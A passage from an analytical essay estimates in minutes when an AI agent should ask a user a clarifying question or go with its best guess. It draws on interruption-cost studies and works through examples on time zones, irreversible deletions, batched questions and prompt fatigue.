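| Microsoft employees (Iqbal and Horvitz) | Time from reopening any suspended application to resuming the task | 11 to 16.5 minutes | Busy |
| People answering e-mails (Mark and colleagues, 2008) | Stress on a 20-point scale | 9.1 to 9.5, compared with 6.9 without interruptions | Busy |
| Nurses giving medicines (Westbrook and colleagues, 2010) | Clinical errors | 12.7% relative increase per interruption | Busy |
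| Student programmers (Pu and colleagues) | Disruption on a 7-point scale | 3.8 to 4.6, compared with 1.6 for an assistant that only responded | Watching |
| Simulated customers (Zhang and colleagues) | Attention cost | 1 to 3 units per question | Watching |
| Anthropic employees (Wilmers and colleagues) | Time agents spent waiting for a person | 80% of session time | Busy or away |

Researchers got similar results when they measured the same thing. Students and office workers both acted again within seconds of an interruption. Researchers using stopwatches and those using logging software both found that people stayed away from a piece of work for about 19 to 26 minutes. This longer time is consistent with acting again within seconds because people spend most of it on other work.

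The other rows are harder to combine. We can't convert two points of stress into minutes without deciding how many minutes a point of stress is worth, and the harm of a wrong dose depends on the drug and the patient. The 80 percent figure describes the delay, not the burden on the person. Nearly all the measurements of real people concern busy users. For users who are watching the agent, we have mainly ratings by student programmers and scores from simulated conversations, and for users who are away, we have little beyond the agents' waiting time.

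### Adding up both sides

A question takes the developer time to read and answer, and then *recovery time*, which here means all the working time she loses after answering. Recovery time includes the resumption lag, slower work after that, and the time to correct any slips. The question also delays the agent's work, and how much that matters depends on how soon somebody needs the result.

People lose little time during the interruption lag, the gap between an alert and the switch to it, because they keep working. The employees Iqbal and Horvitz studied finished paragraphs at 14 to 16 times their usual rate just before switching to an alert they answered immediately, though that rate comes from gaps of only a couple of seconds.

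A wrong guess costs the user the time to find the mistake, correct it and redo whatever depended on it. It also costs her the recovery time from a second interruption if the mistake comes to light while she is doing something else. The agent doesn't know in advance whether its guess is wrong, so it multiplies this whole loss by the probability that it is. The two options cost the same at the break-even probability:

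break-even probability = (answering time + recovery time + cost of delay) / (loss that an answer would prevent)

This is the threshold from LookOut's rule for a system that must either ask or guess, with minutes in place of utilities.

### An hour lost to a wrong time zone

In this illustrative example, only the recovery time varies. The developer takes one minute to answer the question about the time zone, and the agent has other work to do in the meantime, so there is no delay. If the agent guesses wrong, the developer loses 60 minutes in all, including the later interruption.

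| Recovery time | Where the figure comes from | Cost of the question | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Laboratory tasks | 1.25 minutes | 2% |
| 15 minutes | Logs of office computers | 16 minutes | 27% |
| 23 minutes 15 seconds | Return time of office workers | 24.25 minutes | 40% |

If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that New York is the wrong time zone, it should ask according to the first row and guess according to the other two. The agent, question and developer are the same in all three rows.

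The 15-second figure is high for laboratory tasks, where students were working again for most of that time, though more slowly. It is probably too low for a developer interrupted partway through reasoning she had not written down.

The 15 minutes is near the upper end of the times in Iqbal and Horvitz's second phase. That phase may include useful work on other tasks, so 15 minutes is better treated as a pessimistic case than as an estimate.

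The 40 percent figure is based on a misuse of return time, because it counts all the other work the developer did before going back to her proposal as time lost to the agent's question. Return time already includes the interruption itself, so adding a minute for the answer counts that minute twice.

Some of the 23 minutes away may still be wasted. If the question sent her on a detour that wasted a tenth of that time, the recovery time would be about 2.3 minutes and the break-even probability 5.5 percent. Nobody has measured what fraction is wasted. Return time would also matter if the proposal were due at 11:00 and she did not get back to it until 10:50, but then the loss would depend on the deadline, not on her concentration.

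Other studies don't supply the missing number. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* says that a 2008 experiment by Mark and colleagues quantified the recovery cost of poorly timed interruptions, but the experimenters did not measure how long people took to recover.

### A three-minute fix and an irreversible action

Suppose the wrong time zone would show up in the first report and the developer would need only three minutes to have it corrected. If she notices it while she is reviewing the report anyway, she loses three minutes. If someone from finance calls her about it while she is writing, she also has to recover from the interruption. Anyone who assumes a long recovery after the agent's question should assume the same after the call.

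For an irreversible action, suppose the agent deletes the old database table, which has no backup, and the developer needs 40 hours to reconstruct what she can.

| Recovery time | Three-minute fix during a review | Three-minute fix that interrupts her again | 40 hours of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 42% | 38% | 0.05% |
| 15 minutes | Never ask | 89% | 0.7% |
| 23 minutes 15 seconds | Never ask | 92% | 1.0% |

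With a mistake this easy to fix, guessing is usually right. Even with the shortest recovery time, the agent should ask only if it finds two time zones almost equally likely. If fixing the mistake would interrupt her again, a long recovery time adds a lot to both asking and fixing a wrong guess, so the choice depends mostly on whether the agent expects to be wrong. The later interruption matters less when the loss is larger. If the 60 minutes in the earlier example were repair time alone, adding a 15-minute recovery would lower the break-even probability from 27 to 21 percent.

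For the deletion, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99 percent sure of the developer's approval, whichever recovery time is right. Forty hours is also a low estimate of the harm if some of the data is permanently lost. But the recovery time matters for actions she almost always approves. If she would object to one deletion in a thousand, the expected loss from deleting without asking is 2.4 minutes per deletion. That is more time than she loses to a question if recovery takes 15 seconds, and much less than she loses if it takes 15 minutes.

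Reducing the loss from a wrong guess is often better than estimating it. If the agent copies the table before deleting it, restoring the copy might take three minutes, and the last column of the report's table no longer applies. Forty hours of reconstruction is 800 times as long as a three-minute fix, while the user time lost to a question is only about 13 times as long with log-based recovery times as with laboratory ones. An agent may therefore improve its choices more by finding out what depends on a decision than by better estimating the user's recovery time.

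### Prices from other studies

Researchers who build agents usually penalize a question in the units of their benchmark. We can convert these penalties to time by assuming again that a failed task loses 60 minutes. Dong and colleagues deducted between 0.01 and 0.20 per question from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, or between 36 seconds and 12 minutes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' penalty of 0.0005 in the household tasks comes to about two seconds, less time than it takes to read most questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, mainly counts the text the assistant generates, so a six-word question adds little to the total even if the developer has to phone the finance department to answer it.

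Zhang and colleagues measured how much questions improved the outcome, which allows a different check. If each point of reward lowers the chance of losing an hour by one percentage point, it saves 0.6 minutes. Going from no questions to one then saves about three and a half minutes per unit of attention, going from one to two saves about two minutes, and questions beyond a limit of three save about one. If a unit takes 1.25 minutes of the user's time, she should allow two or three questions. If it takes 16 minutes, she should allow none, even with the best model, which gained 9.2 points, or 5.5 minutes, per unit at a limit of three questions. An average first question would save 16 minutes per unit only if a failed task lost her more than four and a half hours.

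Some earlier systems measured interruptions in money. One participant in Horvitz and colleagues' study of BusyBody put the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If an hour of the developer's time is worth $60, a dollar equals one minute. With that minute as the recovery time, the question takes two minutes in total. The break-even probability for the hour-long loss is then 3 percent, much closer to the laboratory figure than to the log-based one. The dollar figure is one person's valuation of an alert in 2004, and people tend to underestimate how long an alert keeps them away.

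The cost of a question also depends on the time of day and on how the question arrives. Users of the system in *Coordinates* (2013) could set default costs for free periods at different times of the day and week, as well as costs for interrupting their meetings. In an example from *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, a telephone call had the highest expected cost of six kinds of interruption, and a silent on-screen thumbnail had the lowest.

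An agent can take the user's time into account without a numerical estimate. In *LHAW* (2026), a model whose instructions described the user as a very busy executive gained more from each question than one whose user was described as a supervisor, but its task score was 56 percent instead of 64.9. If each point is again worth 0.6 minutes, the user loses 5.3 minutes per task because of the lower score. Asking fewer questions is worthwhile only if the omitted questions would have taken longer than that in total. The agent would have to omit at least five questions if the user needs 15 seconds to recover from each, but only one if recovery takes 15 minutes.

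### How long repairs take

The time lost to a wrong guess is even less certain than the time lost to a question. *SWE-chat* shows how often users objected to an agent's work, but we can't tell from that count how many minutes the repairs took.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba that comes closer to measuring this time. When customer service chats of one kind passed from an AI system to a human worker, they lasted 40.8 percent longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, so a 20-minute chat would take about 28 minutes. These lengths may include time the customer spent with the AI, so they do not directly measure how long the worker needed to fix the problem. The result does suggest that taking over a failed attempt can take longer than starting fresh.

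The agent's share of the cost of rework is small. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured what it costs to run AI models on programming tasks at different reasoning settings. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost was $0.27 at the low setting and $1.24 at the extra-high one. At $60 an hour, even the higher figure equals about 74 seconds of the developer's time. Having the agent redo the sales report therefore costs little if she only has to name the right time zone, but much more if she has to read all the code again.

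Mistakes that nobody notices can cost far more. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated software teams of people and agents in 432 scenarios. It counted the agents' charges, the harm from bugs that reach users, and developers' time, including time spent supervising agents and helping them when they got stuck. The bugs that reached users were the largest cost, larger than labour. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about bugs, and it doesn't give a price for a single question. But it is a reason to include mistakes that the developer doesn't catch the same day when estimating the loss from a wrong guess.

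### Five questions at once

Batching saves recovery time. Suppose the agent has five questions for the developer, each takes a minute to answer, and each interruption needs 15 minutes of recovery. Asked separately, they cost

5 × (1 + 15) = 80 minutes

Asked together, they cost

5 × 1 + 15 = 20 minutes

With a 15-second recovery, the totals are 6.25 and 5.25 minutes, so batching saves only one minute instead of an hour.

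Batching can also justify questions that would not be worth asking separately. If each of the five guesses has a 10 percent chance of losing an hour, the expected loss is 6 minutes per guess. That is less than the 16 minutes a separate question would take, so the agent should guess rather than ask separately. But the five guesses together have an expected loss of 30 minutes, and asking all five questions in a batch would take only 20. Once the agent has decided to interrupt her, each additional question adds only one minute, so its break-even probability falls from 27 percent to less than 2. A batch can still be too long, because people may answer a long form carelessly.

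The calculation assumes that all five questions are ready at the same time. An agent repairing a program may not discover the fifth until it has settled the first. If it can't continue without an answer, holding back the first question leaves it idle, and it may never reach the others. If it can continue, it has to build on an assumption and may have to redo the work.

Each question the agent holds back saves one recovery time. Holding it is worthwhile if

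probability of a wrong assumption × rework before the answer + cost of delay < recovery time

If an assumption has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, delay itself causes no loss, and the developer needs 15 minutes to recover from an interruption, the agent can hold its question as long as a wrong assumption would lead to less than 75 minutes of rework. If she recovers in 15 seconds, the limit is 75 seconds. Rework is the developer's time plus the agent's time, with the agent's time converted into the amount of her own time she thinks it is worth. An agent can often safely continue with a draft that she won't read until she has answered, but not with a change that three colleagues will start using in the meantime.

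### When the user is watching or away

A developer who is watching the agent has no other task to resume after answering a question. If she answers in 20 seconds and a wrong guess would lose an hour, the break-even probability drops to 0.6 percent. But because she is watching, she would probably also notice a wrong guess and correct it in about three minutes, which raises the break-even probability to 11 percent. An agent that accounted only for her quick answers would ask her far too often.

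If she is away, she can answer when she returns, perhaps between tasks, with no recovery time. If the delay does no harm, the question takes only one minute of her time and the break-even probability is under 2 percent. If waiting overnight makes the report late and that does as much damage as losing two hours of her time, waiting is worse than even a certain mistake. The agent should then continue with its best guess and leave the question where she will see it in the morning.

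To use these figures, the agent has to know which situation applies. The models in *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* predicted whether an interruption would have a low, medium or high cost. They were right 73 percent of the time for one person and 64 percent for another, compared with 53 and 37 percent for always guessing that person's most common cost level. These results probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers divided about five hours of activity per person into two-second pieces and chose the test pieces at random. Most test pieces therefore came from the same stretches of work as the training pieces.

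A model trained on one of the two people was right only 28 to 32 percent of the time for the other, which is worse than always guessing the most common state. An agent that applies the same fixed model of busyness to everyone could therefore do more harm than one that makes no prediction. Horvitz and colleagues' personal models, which distinguished only busy from not busy, were right in 70 to 87 percent of test cases across four people.

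### Wrong answers and misplaced confidence

The calculation so far assumes that the developer always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that she names the wrong time zone 10 percent of the time, perhaps because she doesn't know which one finance uses, and that her wrong answers do as much damage as the agent's wrong guesses. Her error rate adds to the break-even probability, raising it from 2 to 12 percent with a 15-second recovery and from 27 to 37 percent with a 15-minute one. If the agent is more likely to be right than she is, it shouldn't ask her.

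The agent can also misjudge how likely it is to guess wrong. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance when the true chance is 30 percent. With a 15-second recovery it still asks, so its overconfidence does no harm. With a 15-minute recovery it guesses, and the expected loss is 18 minutes instead of the 16 minutes lost by asking. An estimate of 1 percent does more damage, because the agent then guesses in both cases, and with the short recovery the expected loss is almost 17 minutes more than if it had asked.

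It is practically impossible to verify that an agent has enough confidence to take an irreversible action without asking. If a person takes 15 seconds to recover from a question, the agent would have to know that fewer than one in 1,920 of its deletions is unwanted. To show this with 95 percent confidence, someone would have to check about 5,800 deletions and find none that were unwanted. A rule based on the type of action, such as always asking before deleting something without a backup, doesn't need this evidence.

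### Prompts that nobody reads

A question prevents a loss only if the developer considers it. If she catches half of the bad actions the agent proposes, a permission prompt prevents half as much loss as it would if she caught them all, and its break-even probability doubles. If she has grown so used to frequent prompts that she approves everything, each prompt interrupts her without preventing any loss.

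Unnecessary prompts can therefore make necessary ones less useful, and an estimate that counts only the interruption leaves out this harm. Suppose the developer sees 20 important prompts a week, each with a 5 percent chance of stopping a mistake that would waste an hour. If she reads them all carefully, they save her 60 minutes a week. Now the agent adds 200 trivial prompts, and she catches only 70 percent of the mistakes. She loses 18 minutes a week, or about 5 seconds per trivial prompt, in addition to the time she spends on those prompts. If each mistake would waste 40 hours, she loses 12 hours a week, or 3.6 minutes per trivial prompt. These numbers are invented because the studies of approval rates don't show how many bad actions people miss.

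### Choosing a recovery time without knowing the right one

An agent whose inputs are slightly wrong may still make nearly the best choice. Wang and colleagues gave their controller wrong estimates of how often a search would succeed and how often the person was available. Its average cost rose from 0.10 percent above the optimum to at most 0.74 percent above, though the worst case was 10 percent above. Those errors were moderate, such as halving a probability, whereas the two plausible recovery times in the time zone example differ by a factor of 60.

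In that example, the agent should guess if the chance of a wrong guess is below 2 percent and ask if it is above 27 percent, whichever recovery time is used. Between those values, the better choice depends on the recovery time. At 10 percent, guessing when recovery takes 15 seconds loses 4.75 minutes more on average than asking, and asking when recovery takes 15 minutes loses 10 minutes more than guessing.

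An agent that considers both recovery times equally likely can average the time lost to a question in each case, 1.25 and 16 minutes, to get 8.6 minutes. It should then ask when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 14 percent. If it can see that the developer usually goes straight back to her proposal after answering, it should give more weight to the shorter time and ask more readily.
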